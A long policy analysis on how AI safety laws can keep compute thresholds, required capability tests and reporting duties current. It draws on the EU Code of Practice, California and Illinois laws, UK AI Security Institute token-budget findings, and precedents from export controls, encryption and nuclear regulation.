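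The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting developers revise their own safety frameworks, which all three laws require at least yearly where appropriate. It is less helpful for the compute threshold, because transparency requirements can't reveal much about developers they don't cover.

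In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They also want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Under their approach, the first assessment is important because a narrow threshold would limit the evidence available for the second.

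The Center for Data Innovation worries more about laws covering too many models. It calls unnecessary coverage a "compliance tax" and argues that it makes an exceptional set of rules less focused. It also warns that legal definitions will diverge, which is one reason it wants a single federal definition based on capabilities.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer to keep compute as the first filter because, they argue, models trained with more compute still tend to perform better when inference compute is equal. The Center for Data Innovation argues that training compute is a poor measure for reasoning models, because they do much of their computation when they answer. Both claims can be true. Training compute can be a reasonable way to compare models built at about the same time, but a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations becomes a worse guide to capability each year.

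A federal capability definition would also reduce the conflict between states, but it would take time to develop and would depend on tests that many developers don't yet have to run. Until it exists, the states' practical choice is to keep the 10^26 threshold or move it. California's department will be the first required to recommend which to do, and the Carnegie report and the Center for Data Innovation would probably support erring in opposite directions.

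## How are the required tests themselves kept current?

Even with a well-chosen compute threshold, someone has to notice when a required test has become too short or too easy to show what a new model can do. The EU relies mostly on broad wording that becomes stricter as testing practice improves. Fixed lists and amounts are easier to check, but recent British results suggest that a fixed amount can quickly become far too small.

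### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act doesn't list the tests that developers of models with systemic risk must run. Details of the testing are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance another way.

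The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A developer that repeats last year's tests can therefore fall short of the Code even if the text hasn't changed. A less advanced method is acceptable only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

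The same standard applies to elicitation. At a minimum, testers must match the skill and effort that people likely to misuse the model would put into drawing out its abilities. They must also test it with the kinds of tools that ordinary users are expected to give it.

The clauses on resources are just as open-ended. Evaluators must have "adequate compute budgets", which means enough for long runs, simultaneous runs, and repeats, and adequate staff, including engineering support to find software faults and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Outside evaluators must also get adequate resources. The Code does give a number for time, offering at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods. An automated benchmark may need far less time than that, and a laboratory trial with volunteers may need far more.

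The Code has no formula for what a developer must do when testing becomes cheaper, but the duty to match likely attackers fairly clearly implies that the developer must test with more tokens. Suppose an attacker can spend $10 on each attempt at a hacking task, and $10 buys 50 million tokens. If the price per token halves, the attacker can afford 100 million. A developer that tested with 50 million would have to double its token budget, and its spending would stay about the same.

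A more efficient method is different from cheaper compute. If a developer gets equally reliable results with half the work, the Code's recitals treat this as an advance in the state of the art, and the developer can presumably do less work. The Code is meant to keep protection constant, while the burden on developers can rise or fall.

### When the Code requires new tests

Developers must give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They must update the report sooner if something materially undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples include an increase in the model's inference compute and a material improvement in evaluation methods. A developer that deliberately changes a model, perhaps by letting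 it work on a problem ten times as long, must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Each developer must also reassess its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and consider how it expects to build and use its models over the following 12 months. These duties lead developers to update their testing without any action by the Commission.

The Code's text changes more slowly. Its chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the AI Office is expected to coordinate updates at least every two years. If that period runs from the Commission's endorsement in August 2025, the first update would be due by August 2027. The Act is looser, since Article 56, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice,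 a long journey not over yet*, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate".

In the meantime, officials can change what the Code means in practice by explaining it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories at a meeting on July 17, 2026, that data on how people use a model can be used in its risk assessment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the clauses on responsibility and "appropriate resources". It focuses on responsibility for risk, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and covers resources in less depth.

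### What a fixed test budget misses

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to cap its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens per task. A legislature looking for a firm number could reasonably have copied that cap.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares results at different token caps. One of its measures is the 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes four times out of five. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

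Suppose a rule requires extra security once a model's horizon reaches eight hours. The best models appear to reach only a quarter of that when tested with the smaller budget, but they reach 14 hours with the larger one. AISI had earlier found that horizons measured at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a test that kept the 2.5-million-token cap would take about 13 months to show a 14-hour horizon.

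The delay would probably grow, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the capability trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A fixed token budget can therefore understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

The table gives AISI's other main results.

| Test | Change in token budget | What the smaller budget missed |
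|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | 10 million to 50 million | About 8% of tasks, solved only with the extra tokens |
| The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours | Below 30 million to 30 million or more | Every successful completion |
| Two software benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | A gain of about 25% |
| Multi-step attacks on simulated networks | 10 million to 100 million | Gains of up to 59% |

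The last row comes from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The gains required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, so a developer can't assume that only expert attackers would achieve them. In a separate test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI found that performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

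A cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. In the cyber and software tasks that AISI studied, an agent uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. The cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure that seems to show the limit of the model's ability may only reflect the cap.

Setting the budget in dollars wouldn't reliably solve this. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a 20-fold increase, but Zhu found no fall in the average posted price, so a fixed sum would probably have bought no more tokens on a typical new model. The larger budget still isn't expensive for a frontier developer. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeats.

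Larger budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It also cites results from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software tasks. The case for large budgets is therefore strong for hacking but much less certain for biology or persuasion.

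Even an apparent plateau in scores can mislead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores may level off because the test limits steps or time. A rule requiring 50 million tokens would achieve little if the agent had to stop after 30 steps, so the rule would have to cover step and time limits as well.

### A rule for when to stop

A regulator could require a method for choosing the test budget instead of a fixed number. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still solve harder tasks as the budget rises. A developer using this method would raise the budget until the model stopped solving harder tasks, and would then have some reason to think it had found the model's limit.

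This is promising but could be expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about five percentage points more per doubling. If a rule let testers stop once a doubling added less than two points, they would still be testing at 50 million tokens. They would also need a maximum budget, and any score still rising at that maximum should count as a lower bound.

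AISI and Irregular, a company that worked with it on the tests, also suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls as larger budgets make success possible, then rises as agents waste tokens on hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants to use the model cheaply, but it may be too low for a safety test, because an attacker who needs to break into one valuable system could afford to spend much more.

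Some developers already vary their testing budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code. It reports that cyber tests used flexible token limits and that some tests of weapons-related knowledge counted a success if any of five attempts succeeded.

### When a benchmark stops being useful

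A larger budget can't fix a test that has become too easy. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, came out in April 2018. By May 2019, models had outscored non-expert humans, and researchers released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021. If a law had named GLUE in 2018, a year later it would have been requiring a test that could barely distinguish the best models.

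In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns that fixed safety benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and that skilled adversaries may get around them. Many benchmarks also cover only narrow risks or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Benchmarks can keep some questions secret, as AI Luminate does, so that developers can't train on them. Vanschoren also recommends red-teaming and monitoring after release, with the most expensive tests reserved for models that are highly capable or meant for high-risk uses.

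The Code similarly requires developers to include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour, and lets them use lighter tests for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one they have already assessed. This saves money on weaker models, but it depends on the lighter tests still working, because a saturated benchmark could make two models look equally capable when one is much more dangerous.

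### Standards bodies and the Omnibus

Technical standards can contain much more detail than laws, and experts can revise them without a vote in parliament. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) review each international standard within five years of publication, and their national members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. They review technical specifications, which are less settled documents, within three years. A committee can start a revision earlier, but writing and approving the new text often takes a couple of years.

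ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, came out in December 2023, so its review is due by the end of 2028. That pace is tolerable for a standard about assigning responsibilities and keeping records, but would be far too slow for one that specified a token budget or a list of benchmarks.

CEN and CENELEC are developing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the EU has published a standard's reference, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission requested the first set in May 2023, and the two bodies missed the deadline of April 30, 2025.

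The delay affected the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, border control or critical infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties to allow time for the standards. The duties for high-risk uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

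Leaving the details to standards kept the law short, but it also meant that a late committee could delay the law. The general-purpose rules avoided this because the Code was ready before enforcement began, but the high-risk rules had no equivalent.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which usually revises its guidance by publishing a draft and inviting comments. The center's predecessor issued draft guidance on the misuse of AI models in July 2024 and a second draft six months later. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is due for a formal review by 2028. Because the guidance is voluntary, NIST can revise it quickly, but a revision doesn't by itself change what any developer must do.

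### Open wording or a fixed list

The Code's wording can accommodate a result like AISI's without an amendment. Once a developer knows that a hacking test needs 50 million tokens, it would struggle to argue that 2.5 million is adequate. Developers have had public notice of the findings since July 3, 2026, when MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported them.

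Proving a breach is much harder. The AI Office would have to find out what budget the developer used, what the state of the art was at the time, and what an attacker could have afforded. With a fixed rule of 50 million tokens, it would only need the test logs. CADE notes that the Code has no formal performance indicators, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. But the office did send its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

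Open wording also makes planning difficult, especially for a small developer that can't see how its larger rivals test their models. Those rivals do much of the testing research, so they have some influence over what counts as state of the art. The definition's phrase "beyond best practice" should stop them from lowering the standard by all doing less, but an official would still need evidence that better methods were available.

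With a fixed list of tests, by contrast, developers know the cost in advance and officials can check compliance quickly, but developers have little reason to exceed the minimum and may train their models to pass the named tests.

The best arrangement is probably an open duty plus a short list of minimums that the regulator can change without new legislation. For hacking tests, the list could require results at 2.5 million, 10 million and 50 million tokens, so that officials can see whether the score is still rising. Each minimum should have a review date but stay in force until a new one replaces it. If minimums expired on a set date, developers would have no minimum to meet whenever a replacement was late.

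## What must be reported so that updates rest on evidence?

To decide whether to change a threshold or a test, an agency needs to know how much compute developers use for training, what it costs them, how much they spend on evaluations, what the evaluations find, and what goes wrong after release. Agencies get some of this information under current laws, mostly in confidence, but no law appears to require developers to report what their evaluations cost.

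### Who reports what

The table draws on Erben and colleagues and European Commission guidelines (2025) for the EU, the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and a National Law Review summary of the Illinois law.

| Data | Duty that supplies it | Recipient | How often | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | AI Act notification, for models above 10^25 operations | Commission | Once, within two weeks | No |
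| Training compute, training time, energy use | AI Act technical documentation, for all general-purpose models | AI Office or national authorities | On request | No |
| Cost of training | None found | | | |
| Cost of evaluations | None found | | | |
| Capability and risk results | Model reports under the EU's Code of Practice | AI Office | At least every six months, with exceptions | Not in full |
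| Capability and risk results | Large developers' transparency reports in California and Illinois | The public | With each new or substantially modified model | Yes, in summary |
| Risks from internal use | California risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Compliance and internal controls | Illinois audits, from 2028 | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Yearly | Summary and redacted report |
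| Incidents | EU serious-incident reports | AI Office | After each incident | No |
| Incidents | California incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only in a yearly anonymised report |

Only the EU collects figures on training compute. California's transparency reports must give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not give the number of operations used to train it. A developer that publishes a report suggests that its model is above 10^26 operations, but doesn't have to show by how much. California's Department of Technology therefore has to review the state's compute threshold without regularly receiving compute figures.

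SB 53 does not require companies to report their large computing clusters, but the revoked 2023 US executive order did. According to Erben and colleagues, companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips reach that peak, and running at 40% of it they would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Officials could therefore learn from these reports who was able to train a model using 10^26 operations before anyone had done so.

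California and the EU also define incidents differently. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The European Commission says the duty to report serious incidents covers serious security breaches, including theft of the weights. If an agency compared incident counts between the two, some of the difference would come from these definitions. Deadlines also vary, with Illinois requiring reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days.

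California's first anonymised incident report is due on January 1, 2027, the same day as the Department of Technology's first assessment, so the department can't count on having it in time. The Office of Emergency Services may pass individual reports to other state agencies, but it doesn't have to.

### The missing cost of evaluations

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois requires much the same, but neither requires developers to report the money or staff time spent. The EU's Code requires adequate compute budgets for evaluators, so the AI Office may learn something about resources, but it wouldn't learn from this what an evaluation costs.

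The European Commission lets developers leave evaluations and red-teaming out of their training compute because testing doesn't make a model more capable. This is sensible, since a developer just below the threshold might otherwise test less to stay under it. But it also means that the only quantity developers must add up leaves out testing, and the cost of testing is what the people updating the requirements would most like to know.

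A statistical office compiling an index of evaluation costs would therefore have no official source. It would have to use researchers' bills, such as the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on their agent leaderboard, or whatever figures developers volunteer. The Future of Life Institute found token limits and attempt counts in some disclosures, but calculating a bill from them would also require prices and staff costs.

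### Counting the operations

Measuring a model's training compute requires deciding which operations to count. The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for failed experiments, for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and for training a larger model that it distils into this one.

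Erben and colleagues recommended leaving all reusable synthetic data out of compute counts, partly because auditors can rarely tell which model produced it. SB 53's rule for counting compute doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. Its total under EU rules is 1.1 × 10^26, but in California it could argue that the model is below the 10^26 threshold.

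Developers can then estimate the total in two ways. The hardware-based method uses records of the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × rated operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve. In the Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 720 million chip-seconds. At a rated speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 operations.

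The parameter-based method uses the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This estimate is only about 6% below the more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues compare it with. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the developer counts only the active ones.

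Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique, and doesn't reveal the model's design. Its weak point is that it depends on utilisation, which varies widely between runs. A run estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 operations assuming 40% utilisation would be estimated at only 9 × 10^24 assuming 30%, which is below the EU's threshold.

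The European Commission accepts either method, or another, if the developer's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report 9.3 × 10^24 for a model that used 1.2 × 10^25. A developer that deliberately chose the low end wouldn't be giving its best judgement. Officials would struggle to prove this, but they can examine the assumptions the developer has to document.

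### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that officials can compare them. To train Llama, for example, Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the usual training time of two to four months. If Meta had declared a tenth of that compute, the implied training time would have been about a week, and officials would have had good reason to ask for the logs.

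The comparison catches only large errors, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. If a developer used 1.5 × 10^25 operations and declared 9 × 10^24, the gap would be within the normal range. The developer also supplies the figures for both calculations, so it could alter both.

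Erben and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates with the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one. If the estimates are 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24 and the model falls below the EU's threshold, while an ordinary average of 1.05 × 10^25 would put it above. An agency mainly worried about under-reporting would do better to use the higher estimate and let the developer contest it.

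Evidence from outside the developer is more convincing. Cloud companies keep billing and performance records that show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, some developers have close ties to their cloud company, and a determined developer could split a run between several companies. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary check, in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figure it reports.

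Officials can also use a model's performance to check its declared compute. If the model performs unusually well for that amount, either the declaration is wrong or the developer has found a more efficient method. Officials updating the requirements would want to know in either case.

None of this would detect a developer that declares nothing. To find such developers, Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a map of large clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs the training cluster and knows the real total may not qualify.

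### Who gains from a wrong number

A company just above a compute threshold can avoid the duties it triggers by underreporting its compute. Companies that want lighter duties also have a reason to overstate what compliance costs. If a company tells legislators that compliance costs $5 million when it costs $2 million, the case for a higher threshold looks stronger.

Whether a developer gains by understating or overstating its figures depends on the rule. Under SB 1047's $100 million cost condition, a developer near the threshold would have had reason to understate its training costs. If a threshold were instead set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, the developer of that run could overstate its compute to raise the threshold and exempt its own smaller models.

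Penalties are an uneven deterrent. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue wouldn't face it for wrongly treating its model as exempt.

Audits can check records that a developer would never publish, such as chip logs and invoices. Illinois auditors must be independent and have expertise in frontier-model safety, but they assess compliance and internal controls, so the state would have to amend the law if it wanted them to verify costs and compute too. Audits also do little to enforce the threshold, because Illinois requires them only of large frontier developers, and a company that under-reports its compute to avoid coverage won't be audited.

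Independent estimates such as Epoch AI's include companies that no law covers. They are too imprecise to settle a close case, but an agency could still use them to decide which companies to ask for records.

### Pooled returns and shared forecasts

An agency could collect evaluation costs through confidential returns and publish only combined figures. Suppose five developers report spending $1 million, $2 million, $2 million, $3 million and $12 million on the same set of tests, but the fifth really spent only $3 million. The false return raises the average from $2.2 million to $4 million, but the median stays at $2 million. A median wouldn't help if most of the developers exaggerated together. With so few frontier developers, the agency would also have to publish very little detail to keep individual returns secret.

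Developers should therefore report the number of attempts, tokens and staff hours in their returns, as well as the money spent. The agency could then price the work itself. AISI paid roughly $10 for a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 2,000 such runs would cost about $20,000. A developer that claimed $500,000 for the same computing would have to explain the difference. Staff costs would be harder to check, but auditors could compare the reported hours with payroll records.

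The EU has the beginnings of a system for pooling forecasts. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each developer must estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may draw on combined forecasts produced with other developers. The Code separately lists forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and compute use among the ways to gather information about a risk. It doesn't require developers to share those forecasts with one another, but the two measures together would allow a joint forecast of efficiency and compute use.

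CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories considered combining companies' estimates into an overall industry view. The AI Office receives each developer's unredacted safety framework, including its risk-tier estimates, within five business days of the framework's confirmation.

Erben and colleagues want the Commission to set the EU's threshold to account for the compute growth expected before the next review, so a joint forecast of that growth would be useful. Developers know their own plans far better than outsiders do. But those that want a higher threshold have a reason to predict rapid growth, so the AI Office should compare each forecast with the training compute the developer later declares, and give less weight to forecasts from developers that repeatedly overestimate.

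## What happened when other fields tied safety rules to costs?

Regulators in other fields have spent decades adjusting the numbers in their safety rules as costs changed. Cheaper computing led the US government to loosen its export limits on computers, but led NIST to tighten its encryption rules. Nuclear, drinking-water and bank regulators have faced slower changes, yet have still left some numbers unchanged for 20 years or more.

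### Export limits on computers

Fast computers can help a country design nuclear weapons, so the United States requires a licence to export them to some destinations. Until 2006 it rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculated from a machine's design. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the licensing limit changed over time. The figures below from 1996 onward are for countries such as China, India and Russia.

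| Date of change | Speed above which an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for others |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for others |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

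The president chose each new limit without a formula, and a defence law for the 1998 budget year required him to justify it in a report to Congress. The report had to cover whether foreign companies already sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers had, and how such uses would affect US security. The new limit could take effect only after a waiting period, which was at first six months and later 60 days.

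The usual reason for an increase was technical progress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), for example, cites "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". Some increase was unavoidable. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1994 limit would have required a licence for every one sold to a restricted country.

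But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that officials had looked at little except the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the rise in the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, which followed a letter from a coalition of computer companies. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which could reach about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to. The Commerce Department could have formally studied foreign supply, but senior officials told GAO that they didn't have the resources.

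The old limit wasn't much of a burden either. In 2001, exporters applied for 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the department approved 15 of them.

The security analysis was weaker still. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the new limit on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on what the computers could do for a foreign military. GAO found that computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that a computer of 10,000 MTOPS, one-nineteenth of the new limit, would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

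The State Department reasonably replied that buyers could get high speeds without a licence by linking small computers into a cluster. A Defense Department analysis had concluded that clusters weren't as capable as single machines, so the point was open to dispute in 2002, but it became harder to dispute as ordinary computers improved. By 2004 the fastest desktops exceeded 10,000 MTOPS, and a limit set at the level useful to weapons designers would have covered goods in any computer shop. The government probably couldn't have held the limit at that level for long, but it could still have worked out what it was giving up with each new limit.

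The unit was also out of date. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control, but the government kept it for another decade, partly because Congress had written it into law. In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that only a change in the law could remove it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains what was wrong. MTOPS included short, low-precision operations that cheap chips performed well, which overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to separate ordinary computers from the specialised ones that mattered most for national security. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision (64-bit) operations and adds them up over all the processors in a machine:

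adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. If a vector machine and an ordinary one each have a peak speed of 2 trillion operations per second, the vector machine scores 1.8 weighted teraflops and needs a licence, while the ordinary one scores 0.6 and doesn't.

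The Bureau of Industry and Security also acknowledged that it had repeatedly raised one threshold in its regulations without updating another that depended on it. While national-security controls began at 260 MTOPS, it made sense to exempt computers slower than 500 MTOPS from a special review procedure. From 1998 the controls began at 2,000 MTOPS, so no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify for the exemption. An agency that changes an AI compute threshold will have to look for every other clause that depends on it.

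The justifications did not improve under the new formula. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report on the 2006 limit did not fully address the law's requirements. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had reached a similar conclusion about the justification for the increase to 85,000 MTOPS. All these changes still took effect.

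The lesson for AI is that a duty to justify a change needs a consequence for failing to do so. A legislature could require an independent body to confirm that the agency has analysed the risk before a higher threshold takes effect. The comparison with export controls is weaker on foreign supply. Refusing an export licence achieves little if a foreign company sells the same computer, but testing a model can still reveal a danger when a foreign rival sells a similar one. Wide availability is therefore a poorer reason to raise an AI threshold than it was to raise an export limit.

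### The strength of encryption

Cryptographers measure a cipher's security in bits, which describe the work needed to break it. Breaking 80-bit security takes about 2^80 steps, and breaking 112-bit security takes about 2^112, roughly four billion times as many. Computing gets cheaper every year, so attackers can afford more steps and a fixed number of bits gives less protection.

NIST first handled this problem with periodic reviews. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, was adopted in 1977, and NIST and its predecessor reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

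NIST's 2005 guidance on managing cryptographic keys instead gave each level of security an end date. Federal agencies could use 80-bit security until the end of 2010 and 112-bit security until the end of 2030, after which they would need 128 bits. NIST later relaxed the first deadline. Agencies could keep creating digital signatures with 80-bit security until the end of 2013 if they accepted the extra risk, and could check old signatures after that.

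The cryptographers Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul had already shown how to calculate such dates, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They began with a level of protection that they took to be adequate for business at the time, DES in 1982. They then assumed that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. Each time an attacker can afford twice as many steps, the cipher needs one more bit to make up for it:

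required bits in year y = 56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)

The 2/3 is the number of doublings per year from cheaper computing, and the 1/10 is the number from larger budgets. The formula gives a minimum of 69 bits for 1998, when the foundation broke DES, and 93 bits for 2030. Solving it for the year gives the last year in which a given strength is adequate.

| Strength | Comparable RSA key, according to NIST | NIST's end date | Last adequate year under the formula |
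|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1,024 bits | 2010, relaxed to 2013 for signatures | 2013 |
| 112 bits | 2,048 bits | 2030 | 2055 |
| 128 bits | 3,072 bits | None in the 2005 guidance | 2075 |

NIST's guidance and the formula give the same end date for 80-bit security, perhaps by chance, but the guidance ends the use of 112-bit security 25 years before the formula does. Some margin is sensible because organisations take years to replace their systems and some data has to stay secret for decades. An attacker can copy an encrypted file today and wait until breaking it is affordable.

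Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that better mathematics would double the efficiency of attacks on RSA, a widely used system that an attacker can break by factoring a very large number, every 18 months. This was on top of the gain from cheaper computing. The assumption seems to have been too cautious. Their tables stop recommending 1,024-bit RSA keys after about 2002, but researchers set the 2020 factoring record with a number of only 829 bits. AI regulators face the same distinction between cheaper compute and more efficient algorithms.

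That error did little harm, because a longer key only makes a computer work slightly harder. A more serious problem is that an extrapolation can miss a new kind of attack. A large quantum computer could factor RSA's numbers quickly at any practical key size. A draft NIST plan from November 2024 would therefore stop agencies from using RSA after 2035, even with keys rated safe by the formula until 2075.

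Cryptography is probably the best of these precedents for AI, because the rule follows what an attacker can afford and gives users years of warning. The EU's Code of Practice already does something similar for testing, by expecting developers to match the effort of likely attackers. The approach would be much harder to apply to a compute threshold, because nobody yet has a way to calculate how many training operations make a model dangerous, whereas cryptographers can work out how many steps an attack takes. An overly cautious threshold would also be more burdensome than an overly long key, since it would bring developers of harmless models under the law.

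### The price of a radiation dose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require whatever it considers necessary for adequate protection of the public. For improvements beyond that, it usually compares costs with benefits, so it needs a price for avoiding radiation. A person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person. If 1,000 people each receive 0.01 rem, the total is 10 person-rem.

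The agency set its first price, $1,000 per person-rem, in 1975. It adopted the figure as an interim measure because it found no consensus among the studies it considered, which gave values from $10 to $980. A trial policy in 1983 would have adjusted the figure for inflation, but the agency dropped the figure from the final policy in 1986. The agency kept using $1,000 in practice until 1995.

NRC (1995) raised the value to $2,000 and limited it to effects on health. The old figure had also come to stand for other losses outside the plant, such as damaged property. The calculation had two parts:

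dollars per person-rem = value of a statistical life × risk per person-rem

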